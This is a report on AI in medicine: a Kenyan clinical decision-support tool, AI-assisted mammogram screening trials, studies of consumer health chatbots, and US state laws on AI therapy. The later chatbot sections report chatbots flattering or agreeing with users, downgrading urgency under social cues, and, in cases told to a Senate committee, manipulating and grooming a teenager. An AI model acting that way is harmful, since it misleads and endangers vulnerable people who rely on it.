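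The software still depends heavily on the clinician because it works only from what she has typed. It could not have detected the murmur in the baby's heart, but it reminded her to listen. She also forms her own view first, which avoids a weakness of the arrangements in which a physician reads the AI's diagnosis before forming her own.

AI Consult does not help a clinic see more people, which is the main argument for Utah's prescribing pilots. The median consultation took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it in the 2025 study, but 11 minutes in both groups in the 2026 trial. The case for AI Consult rests instead on the quality of care. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths preventable by health care in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system.

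It is less clear where such a tool would help most. Korom and Kiptinness argued in *Primary care in Kenya* (2022) that Penda was an ideal place for decision support because specialists in wealthier countries make fewer mistakes for it to catch. Agweyu and colleagues suspect that Penda's standards were already high enough to hide part of the benefit. Both could be right, since Penda audits and coaches its officers more than many clinics do. An understaffed public clinic may have more errors to correct, but it may also lack the computers, tests and drugs that an officer needs to act on a warning.

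The officer's final say also means less in practice if her employer ranks her by how many red warnings she leaves unresolved, because that ranking treats a correct refusal as a failure. One clinician in the 2025 study complained that the software flagged injections in red even after the clinician had recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. In the trial, the panel judged about 4% of the red-warning advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Penda could fix this by having a physician review a sample of the refusals and count only the unjustified ones against the officer.

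Penda has most of the control over the tool. It chooses the model, writes its instructions, sets the thresholds and can switch it off. Kenya's device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided the tool was outside its remit. Ethics committees and health authorities approved the research, but that is different from supervising the tool in everyday use.

### Learning from the warnings or depending on them

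Clinicians in the 2025 study seem to have learned from using the tool. Among those who had it, the share of visits in which the first check of any field came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians who could not see the warnings. The software checked both groups in the same way, so more lenient warnings can't explain the difference. The clinicians may have become better at medicine, or they may have learned what to type to avoid a pop-up, and the study can't fully separate the two. Those who left the most warnings unresolved slipped back towards the end.

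Relying on the software would be risky, because a plan with a green tick can still be wrong. In the 2025 study, the physician raters found errors in 21% of diagnoses and 34% of treatments from visits that ended in green. An officer who came to treat the tick as approval and checked her own work less carefully would miss many of these errors.

An earlier version of AI Consult, which ran only when officers clicked a button, provides some evidence of how they respond to bad advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations that used this version. The software gave harmful advice in 115 cases, and the officers kept all or part of it in 67 (58%). The officers' first notes contained a risk in 547 cases, but they used the software's advice to remove or reduce it in only 118 (22%).

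Automation bias seems to explain only part of this, because the officers often ignored the software. They changed nothing in 62% of the consultations. When the researchers re-examined the advice that reviewers had called a major safety concern, most of the problems were omissions, such as endorsing a mistake already in the notes. An officer could "follow" that advice by doing nothing. The officers may have been more willing to trust the software when its advice matched their own decisions, which would be a serious weakness in a tool meant to flag their mistakes.

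Unlike Pedersen and colleagues' colonoscopy study of 13 Norwegian endoscopists, none of the Penda studies took the software away from clinicians who were used to it. Penda could do this cheaply by switching some officers to shadow mode for a few weeks. If the share of their first checks that came back red stayed near 35%, they would have kept what they learned. A climb back to 45% would mean they had been relying on the warnings. Physicians would also need to rate the notes, and preferably observe some of the visits, to find out whether the officers had learned to treat patients better or only to avoid triggering warnings. A clinician would have to watch for dangerous cases during the test, because the officers would no longer see the red warnings.

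## Dividing mammogram reading between software and radiologists

At Penda, the software and the clinical officer both assess every patient. The work can also be divided, with software handling some patients or steps and clinicians handling the rest. Breast screening is a good place to test this because radiologists read very large numbers of scans, nearly all of them normal, and cancer registries later show which women turned out to have cancer.

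### How MASAI changed double reading

In most organised screening programmes in Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is called double reading. If either suspects cancer, a consensus meeting usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains that double reading improves accuracy and keeps recalls down but takes a lot of radiologists' time. In southwest Sweden, ordinary double reading finds about five cancers per 1,000 women, so the second radiologist mostly confirms that normal scans are normal.

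The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could select the scans that need that second look. A commercial program called Transpara gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Suppose the 61-year-old woman has her mammogram in Malmö, one of the trial's four sites.

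- If her scan scores 3, one radiologist reads it. He can see the score, but the software marks nothing on the images. If he finds nothing suspicious, she gets a normal result.
- If her scan scores 10, two radiologists read it. Each examines the images unaided, then switches on marks that highlight suspicious areas and rate them from 1 to 98. Either radiologist can send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. In one case from the trial, the marks picked out an invasive cancer 5 mm across.

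Scans that score 8 or 9 get the marks, but only one radiologist reads each scan. A radiologist therefore still examines every scan and makes every decision to recall. The software decides only whether a second radiologist reads the scan. Nobody approves that decision case by case, so the software works at A3 on Liu and Liu's scale for this step.

### More cancers with fewer readings

MASAI enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. After the radiographer took the images, a computer randomly assigned them to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The women and radiographers didn't know the assignment, but the 16 radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to choose which group's scans to read.

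| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |

Cancer detection rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and the number of readings fell by 44%, with almost no change in false positives. Because radiologists had both the scores and the marks, the trial can't show how much each contributed to the extra detection.

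The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the scores to make them less suspicious of low-risk scans and more suspicious of high-risk ones. The radiologists did not simply defer to the software. The researchers told them to recall anyone in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of that group.

### Why cancers between screenings matter more

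Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and women then go through unnecessary treatment, a harm called overdiagnosis. MASAI's evidence on overdiagnosis is mixed. Each group had just three cases of the lowest-grade cancer confined to the milk ducts, and the software group had more triple-negative cancers (16 compared with 6), which are often aggressive. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, which usually means they grow slowly.

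Interval cancers are a better test. Doctors diagnose these after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled one, often because the woman has found a lump. They make up around 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, and tend to be aggressive. If software finds the cancers that matter, there should be fewer interval cancers. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer, which take much longer to count.

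*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a final result of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* counts 82 and 93 cases and announces "12 per cent fewer interval cancers". The difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial narrowly met its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

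The software group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. On those figures, most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Many would probably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier, but some may never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Overdiagnosis would also raise sensitivity, because harmless cancers found at screening count as correct detections.

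MASAI therefore gives good evidence that one radiologist with this software, and a second for the riskiest scans, is about as safe as two without it. It does not establish that fewer women will die. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that the trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis. The trial also used only one program and one make of mammography machine, in one country.

### Results from Scotland, Denmark and England

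*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) tested a different division of work in Aberdeen. Two radiologists read each of 10,889 women's scans as usual, and a program called Mia flagged 1,345 women they had not recalled. Radiologists looked at these women's scans again, mostly for 30 seconds or less, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by ordinary reading. The researchers calculated that Mia could also have replaced the second reader whenever both Mia and the first reader classed a scan as normal, which would have cut readings by up to 31% overall. This was a simulation, so it can't show whether radiologists would read differently if they knew that no colleague would read the scan after them.

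Denmark's capital region already uses AI in routine screening. Screening there found one more cancer per 1,000 women, with 20.5% fewer recalls and 33.5% less reading, according to results cited by De Vries and colleagues. In England, a trial began recruiting in November 2026. It will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites across the UK and test whether most scans need only one specialist, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The NHS has promised that a specialist will still see every scan.

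### Scans that no radiologist reads

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further and compared two ways of reading the same 31,301 women's scans, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. In the first, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the second, Transpara classified every scan with a score of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every woman also had ordinary double reading, so nobody depended on the software alone.

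| | Two radiologists, no AI | Low-risk scans unread |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found 54 cancers that ordinary reading missed, and missed 24 that ordinary reading found. It failed the trial's test on recalls, which allowed a relative increase of 5% when the actual increase was almost 15%. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that it passed, but that does not fit the numbers.)

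Of the 24 missed cancers, 11 were in the 19,917 scans that the software had cleared, about one in 1,800. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, compares those 11 with the 54 that radiologists missed without AI. This makes the software look better than the like-for-like comparison, which is 24 with 54. The trial also couldn't count cancers that both strategies missed, and it has no usable data on interval cancers, because every woman received both kinds of reading.

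ScreenPoint reports that in 91% of those missed cases, which must be ten of the 11, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer. A single radiologist reading all 19,917 low-risk scans, as in MASAI, would therefore have found about six of the 11. At 59 seconds a scan, an average that de Vries and colleagues cite, that is roughly 54 hours of reading for each cancer found. Many women would want a health service to spend those hours. But if the same radiologist could use that time to do biopsies for women waiting to hear whether they have cancer, leaving the low-risk scans unread might do more good.

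### Rajpurkar and Topol's case for role separation

Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol make a general argument for dividing work like this in *Beyond Assistance* (2025), an article in the journal *Radiology*. They call it role separation. Radiologists who get AI help with every case may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, as clinicians did in the trials with planted errors, and they spend time going over what the software has already done. Rajpurkar and Topol would give each side whole tasks, and they describe three patterns for hospitals to try out and adapt:

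- The software starts, for example by collecting the relevant history from the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- The radiologist starts by interpreting the images, and the software then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The hospital sorts the cases. Software handles clear-cut ones alone, radiologists handle complicated ones, and some cases get both.

Sorting the cases is the boldest of these approaches because it is the only one that leaves some scans entirely to the software. Radiologists also can't wrongly overrule the software on those scans. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to cut, and any large saving in reading time would have to come from scans that no radiologist reads.

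MASAI counts against the argument for separating roles, however. Its radiologists shared the work with the software on every scan, and they still found more cancers in fewer readings. They also dismissed most of the software's most urgent warnings, which kept false positives down. Sharing may work better for mammograms than for written diagnoses because a radiologist can check a mark on an image within seconds. Separating roles seems most useful where checking the software takes nearly as long as doing the task, or where people check badly.

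Case sorting also depends on a score that can shift without anyone noticing. When researchers ran Google's mammography software at 12 NHS sites, they had to reset its threshold because the new scans differed from the earlier ones, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Software updates can also shift scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of one program gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. The newer version did better, but the change means that a safety result for one version does not automatically apply to the next.

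Spot checks would not solve this. If radiologists in Córdoba had read a random 5% of the cleared scans, they would have read about 1,000 scans containing, on average, half a cancer. A programme would do better to track the share of scans the software clears each week, test every new version on the same set of known cancers, and trace every interval cancer back to the score the software gave the earlier scan. Tracing interval cancers is the most informative of these checks, but it takes two years.

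### Who answers for a cancer in an unread scan

Suppose a screening programme adopts the Córdoba method. The software scores a woman's scan 4, so no radiologist reads it, and nine months later she finds a lump. No radiologist becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. But the woman still needs someone to explain what happened and, if there was a fault, to compensate her.

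At present, the screening programme should bear most of the responsibility for cancers missed in scans that no radiologist read. ScreenPoint states that Transpara is an aid for physicians reading scans, that nobody should manage patients based on its analysis alone, and that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use. A programme that left scans unread by radiologists would therefore be using the product against its maker's instructions. If regulators later approved autonomous use, the manufacturer could accept liability for misses, as the maker of the eye test does, and the programme would be responsible for its choice of cut-off.

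Deciding whether there was a fault at all is harder. Radiologists miss cancers too, and a court usually asks whether a competent radiologist would have seen the cancer in question. Experts could test this for a scan that no radiologist read by mixing it with others and asking radiologists to read them without knowing the outcome. The woman would have a strong case if most of them spotted the cancer, but if hardly any did, a human reader would probably not have helped her. This seems fairer than treating every cancer in an unread scan as negligence, which would punish a programme for using a method that found 30 more cancers overall.

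A woman diagnosed with cancer after a clear scan may find it easier to accept if two radiologists read the scan than if she learns that nobody did. The programme should tell women beforehand that software alone may clear their scan, and could let them ask for a human reading. The Córdoba researchers want more work on the legal and safety questions before anyone excludes low-risk scans from human reading, Allegretto reports. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist. The Córdoba researchers have since added some of the missing evidence, but no programme should let software clear scans alone until a trial has counted the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

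### Hinton's forecast and the number of radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that software would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Ten years on, he was partly right about the software. In the study of 115,973 NHS mammograms, Google's system detected 54% of the cancers found over 39 months, compared with 44% for the first radiologist, at a similar rate of false alarms. But results vary widely between programs and places, and reading mammograms is a narrower task than interpreting most other scans.

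Hinton was wrong about the jobs. Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Lohr also reported that Hinton now said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts that year, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*. In its 2024 census, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated that Britain was 29% short of consultant radiologists and predicted a 39% shortage by 2029. The college represents radiologists and has an interest in more posts, but the recruitment figures also suggest strong demand.

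The MASAI trial helps explain why better software has not replaced radiologists. The AI group needed 48,444 fewer mammogram readings, a 44% reduction. At 59 seconds per reading, that saves about 800 hours for every 53,000 women screened, or 20 weeks' work for one full-time radiologist. But radiologists also read other kinds of scan, take biopsies, meet patients and advise surgeons, so their total workload falls by much less than 44%.

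These figures are a limited guide to future demand for radiologists. They mostly describe hospitals in 2024 and 2025, when few had let software read anything alone. A shortage can also hide the effect of automation, because employers use the time saved to fill staffing gaps. Demand could still fall if software took over several kinds of scan at once.

### Khullar on efficiency and the demand for care

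Dhruv Khullar, a physician and health policy researcher, took up this question in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 2026. Weill Cornell Medicine's *How Will AI Impact the Future of the Clinical Workforce?* summarises his argument that AI could expand the clinical workforce in the long run, even if it replaces some jobs. He draws on three ideas from economics:

- Jevons paradox: making something more efficient can increase its total use. Cataract surgery became quicker and safer, so many more people had it.
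- The "lump of labour" fallacy: people wrongly assume that there is a fixed amount of work to do. New treatments create new kinds of work.
- O-ring theory, after the faulty part that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger: when one weak step can ruin the result, automating some steps may make the people who do the others more valuable.

Screening is a good test of the first idea, because a programme decides how many women to invite. In Córdoba, the AI strategy saved about 650 hours of reading, at 59 seconds a scan, and led to about 220 more recalls. If each recall took a radiologist an hour, the extra work would use up about a third of the time saved. The programme would still need less radiologist time if it invited the same number of women.

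Radiologists' remaining work depends on how health services use the hours that software saves. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that guidelines have recently recommended mammograms for women in their forties and early seventies as well, which will add to the workload. Software can also create work, as in the ScreenTrustMRI trial, where AI selects women for an additional MRI scan. MRI is better than a mammogram at finding cancer early, but somebody has to read the scans. NHS England hopes its trial will free hundreds of specialists to test and treat people with cancer.

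Khullar's argument is therefore plausible for radiology while radiologists are scarce and many patients are waiting. It is weaker where demand is already met, or where an employer would rather cut its wage bill than treat more people. More care is also not always better, so high employment among radiologists doesn't show that patients benefit. If cheaper reading leads a clinic to scan healthy people who have little to gain, false alarms and harmless findings will keep its radiologists busy too.

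## Chatbots without a clinician, and laws that reserve therapy for people

A screening programme decides whether a radiologist looks at a woman's mammogram. When she asks a chatbot why she feels dizzy, she decides for herself whether to involve a clinician. She also picks the chatbot, chooses what to tell it and judges the answer. The company controls how the software behaves, but only she checks the advice before acting on it, and she suffers most if it is wrong.

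### How many people ask

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June and found that 51% use AI chatbots. Half of those users, or about a quarter of all adults, ask what is causing their symptoms. Among users, 44% look up treatments, 39% get help with laboratory results, and 29%, or about 15% of all adults, use a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of the people who ask about health, 46% call the information extremely or very helpful and 5% call it unhelpful. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who gets wrong advice may never find out.

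Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) announced another widely quoted figure, that 51% of adults had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional. But the polling firm SSRS's own title, *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI*, limits the finding to AI users, which is more consistent with Pew's numbers.

Companies now build products for these questions. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. It is free and available at any hour, advises people how urgently to see a clinician, and accepts questions about emergencies. The start-up Certuma wants the first FDA approval for an independent AI physician and already offers advice and prescriptions in Argentina, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*. One of Certuma's main funders is Joe Lonsdale, whose Cicero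 Institute wrote the model bill for licensing medical AI.

### The Oxford experiment

The best test of whether such advice helps ordinary people is a University of Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios. For each one, they chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that had led to that choice. Four other doctors had drawn up the list of relevant conditions.

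The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
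| Named one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The participants did much worse than the models. No group of chatbot users listed a relevant condition in more than 34.5% of its answers, while eWeek reports that the group without a chatbot did so in 47%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care, and only 43% of answers overall were right. Choosing the right level of care probably matters more to a patient than naming the illness, so the fairest summary is that the chatbots did not help. The Spokesman-Review reports the 34% as the chatbots' own accuracy, but it measures the answers of the people using them.

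### Where the conversations broke down

With the full scenario, the models could have named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 conversations. They named one in about 69, and participants included one in their final answer in at most 34.

The first loss came partly from what people left out of their messages. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely and found that in 16, the participant's first message lacked important information. Only seven of those 16 participants added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. When two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

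The second loss came when participants failed to pick out the right answer after the chatbot had mentioned it. The chatbot suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of its suggestions were correct. Participants had to choose among them, and their choices were only slightly more accurate, at 39%. One participant explained that the AI had "seemed pretty confident".

The study is limited because its participants were not ill. A person with a real headache knows things that a script leaves out and has more reason to read the answer carefully, but she may also be frightened or in pain.

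Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with AI programs playing patients. These simulated patients listed a relevant condition in 61% of cases, and they did well in different scenarios than people did. Tests with simulated patients, such as MIRA's, may therefore reveal little about how a system will perform with the public.

### Tests of newer chatbots

All three models in the Oxford study are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with them. Recent tests mostly use written cases or simulated patients.

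Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's product soon after its launch. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), the product recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that needed only care at home. In borderline cases, its recommendation was far more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care, if the message mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor. A benchmark of respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found that GPT-5.5 was the best of three models, but all three recommended too little urgency in some cases.

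In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested how models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic handle the start of a conversation. In July 2026 they gave the models four cases that opened with a vague message. In one, the patient is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. It emerges only later that the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which can be fatal. All three models began with advice on home care, and none asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines.

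In 9 of 12 conversations across the four cases, the models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask first reduced that to zero, so companies could easily fix part of the problem. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines in its first reply. The test was small, with one run of each case per model, and it can't show how often real patients come to harm.

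### What a clinician's questions add

*CARE-Bench* uses the message "I feel dizzy" from a 61-year-old woman as an example. She can look after herself if she has skipped breakfast and feels better within minutes, but she needs an ambulance if one side of her body is weak. A clinician would ask about weakness, which she might not mention herself because she may not know it matters or may blame it on sleeping badly.

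The Oxford results suggest that this skill has three parts. A clinician asks for facts the patient did not know were important, decides which of several explanations fits best, and makes sure the patient understands what to do next. Chatbot users had to do all three largely by themselves. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients that gives an idea of how much the first part matters. For 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis.

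None of this proves that only people can take a patient's history. The Oxford study had no group that talked to a doctor, so it can't show how much better a doctor would have done. Google's g-AMIE, which was built to interview patients, covered more warning signs than the clinicians it was compared with. Ordinary chatbots may therefore lack this skill because their makers trained them to answer questions. A company that claims its chatbot can take a history should test it with members of the public, as Bean and colleagues recommend.

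### What the therapy laws prohibit

Most states let adults ask a chatbot about symptoms such as dizziness, but several have decided that patients should not manage psychotherapy software on their own.

Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. The act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and bars companies from offering AI as a therapist. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work such as appointments and billing, but may not let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The state can fine a company or individual up to $10,000 per violation.

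At least five more states restricted AI in mental health care in 2026, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). The table draws on National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026).

| State | Chatbots that offer therapy | Therapists who use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Therapy must come from a qualified professional | May use AI's treatment suggestions after review, but not AI that detects emotions |
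| Nevada | Companies may not offer them | Administrative tasks only |
| Colorado | Companies may not present AI as a therapist; health plans may not pay for AI therapy from 2027 | May use AI's treatment plans after reviewing and approving them |
| Maine | Therapy must come from a qualified professional | Same as Colorado |
| Rhode Island, from January 2027 | Therapy must come from a qualified professional | May not use AI to decide on treatment, with limited exceptions |

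Vermont also requires a qualified professional, and Tennessee bans companies from presenting AI as a therapist. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI. California would have joined the stricter states, but Governor Newsom vetoed SB 903 on 30 September 2026. He thought the bill was too broad, partly because it would have required a clinician to approve even routine screening results. Its author plans to reintroduce it.

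Colorado's law lets a therapist use software to transcribe sessions if the client consents in writing, and to draft a treatment plan if she reviews and approves it. She may not set the client up with a chatbot that continues the therapy between sessions, because AI may take part in therapeutic conversation only while she is taking part too. National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI* lists exceptions for research under an ethics board, wellness tools such as guided meditation, and products that the FDA has authorised.

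Her licensing board can discipline her if she breaks these rules (Sullivan, 2026, *Behavioral Health Law Ledger*). A company that advertises its chatbot as equivalent to a therapist breaks Colorado's consumer protection law. But the man can open an ordinary chatbot at midnight and talk about his depression for three hours. The company breaks neither rule if it never claims to offer therapy. The law regulates therapists and advertising much more tightly than these conversations.

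### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a chatbot for therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested it on 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The trial randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 to a waiting list.

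Among Therabot users, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average in those with depression, and symptoms of anxiety fell by 31% in those with anxiety. These figures overstate the chatbot's effect because people on the waiting list also improved. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it, so the chatbot accounts for about 3.5 points, which is still a large effect for a month's treatment. Participants used the chatbot for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

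The trial does not show that Therabot could replace a therapist, because it did not compare the two. The researchers who ran it had also developed the software. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in if someone was in danger or the chatbot answered badly, a safeguard that a commercial product might not provide. The comparison group was on a waiting list and knew they were not being treated, which can make a treatment look better than it is.

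### Harm from general-purpose chatbots

The deaths that prompted many of these laws involved chatbots that nobody had tested as therapy. Chatlani's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* describes parents' testimony to a US Senate committee in September 2025. Megan Garcia said chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed her son Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide at 14. Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

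Families have sued several AI companies, and in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. These cases are good evidence that conversations with chatbots can go badly wrong, but they can't show how often that happens or how many people chatbots have persuaded to get help.

Long conversations may be the main danger. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested how chatbots respond to one message. In one part of the study, GPT-5 missed none of the 28 most urgent cases, though it chose the right level of urgency in only 45.5% of cases overall and tended to choose too high a level. A chatbot that passes this test could still respond badly after weeks of agreeing with a lonely teenager.

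New York has therefore regulated what companion chatbots can say to minors. From January 2027, they may not tell anyone under 18 that they are real people with emotions, flatter them, or encourage secrecy, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek damages or have the chatbot shut down. This seems to address the reported harms better than a ban on calling software a therapist, although some of the law's categories are vague.

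### The case for reserving therapy, and the reply

Supporters of the therapy laws make a safety argument first. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is dangerous when someone believes his family would be better off without him. A therapist can disagree, notice that he has stopped sleeping, and phone for help. The argument is strong for general chatbots and for people in crisis. It is weaker for a tested product with staff on call, and a law could require such testing and staffing instead of a human therapist.

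Another reason to reserve therapy for people is accountability. Therapists have a duty of confidentiality and can lose their licence, and clients know whom to complain to. But a company can pay damages and accept conditions on its product, so this reason too supports regulating chatbots rather than excluding them. Until a state sets such conditions, requiring a licensed person is a simple way to ensure that someone is accountable.

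The third argument would apply even to a perfectly safe chatbot. Kyle Mullica, one of the Colorado law's sponsors, said in EIN Presswire's *Law to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Goes into Effect* that no algorithm can replace the connection that human professionals bring to treatment. If part of the value of therapy is that another person knows your troubles and takes them seriously, software can't supply that part, however much the symptoms improve. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, found that majorities wanted only human providers to give emotional support. The argument supports making therapists available, but it does not obviously justify stopping an adult who has no therapist, or doesn't want one, from using a chatbot.

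Zikry, who works for an AI care company, made the opposing case in the Los Angeles Times, writing that most Americans are choosing "between AI and nothing". His argument depends on AI being better than nothing. For physical symptoms, the Oxford study suggests that it may not be, because people without AI usually search the internet, and those who searched did at least as well as those who used AI. For depression and anxiety, the Therabot trial gives his argument some support. Its control group was on a waiting list, which is a poor stand-in for therapy but a good match for the situation of people who can't get it.

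A state that requires a human therapist could keep Therabot off the market even though it has evidence from a randomised trial, while people remain free to confide in general chatbots with no such evidence. Colorado's exception for FDA-authorised products largely avoids this problem for therapists who want to use one, and other states could copy that exception.

Cheap chatbots could also reduce access to human therapists, because an insurer that pays for AI therapy has less reason to pay for a therapist. Colorado's ban on insurers paying for AI therapy removes that incentive, but patients who would benefit from a tested chatbot must then pay for it themselves. A narrower rule could let insurers cover proven chatbots but forbid them to count these towards their duty to provide enough therapists.

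### What people accept when a human reviews the AI

Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports on a June survey that covered eight tasks. For each task, people could say they were open to "AI doing this on its own", open to "AI doing this if a human does a final review", or "not open to AI doing this". Most of those who chose none of these answers were unsure.

| | On its own | With a final human review | Not open |
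|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering prescription refills | 17% | 53% | 21% |
| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% |
| Explaining laboratory results | 8% | 53% | 31% |
| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% |
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% |

In one survey, very few people wanted AI to diagnose alone, but half accepted it in some form. 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor used AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, so some people who are open to AI in principle are uncomfortable with its use in their own care.

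A West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 adults asked about a weaker safeguard, in which AI makes diagnosis or treatment decisions but the patient's doctor can change or override them. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 56% would be comfortable with this arrangement, while only 9% would want AI to decide without a doctor's review. Doctors underestimated patients' comfort, as just 36% thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override.

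The two surveys describe different jobs for the doctor. A doctor who does a final review looks at every case, while one who can override the AI may never look at most of them, as in the last stage of Utah's prescribing pilots. People answering the Gallup question may not have noticed the difference.

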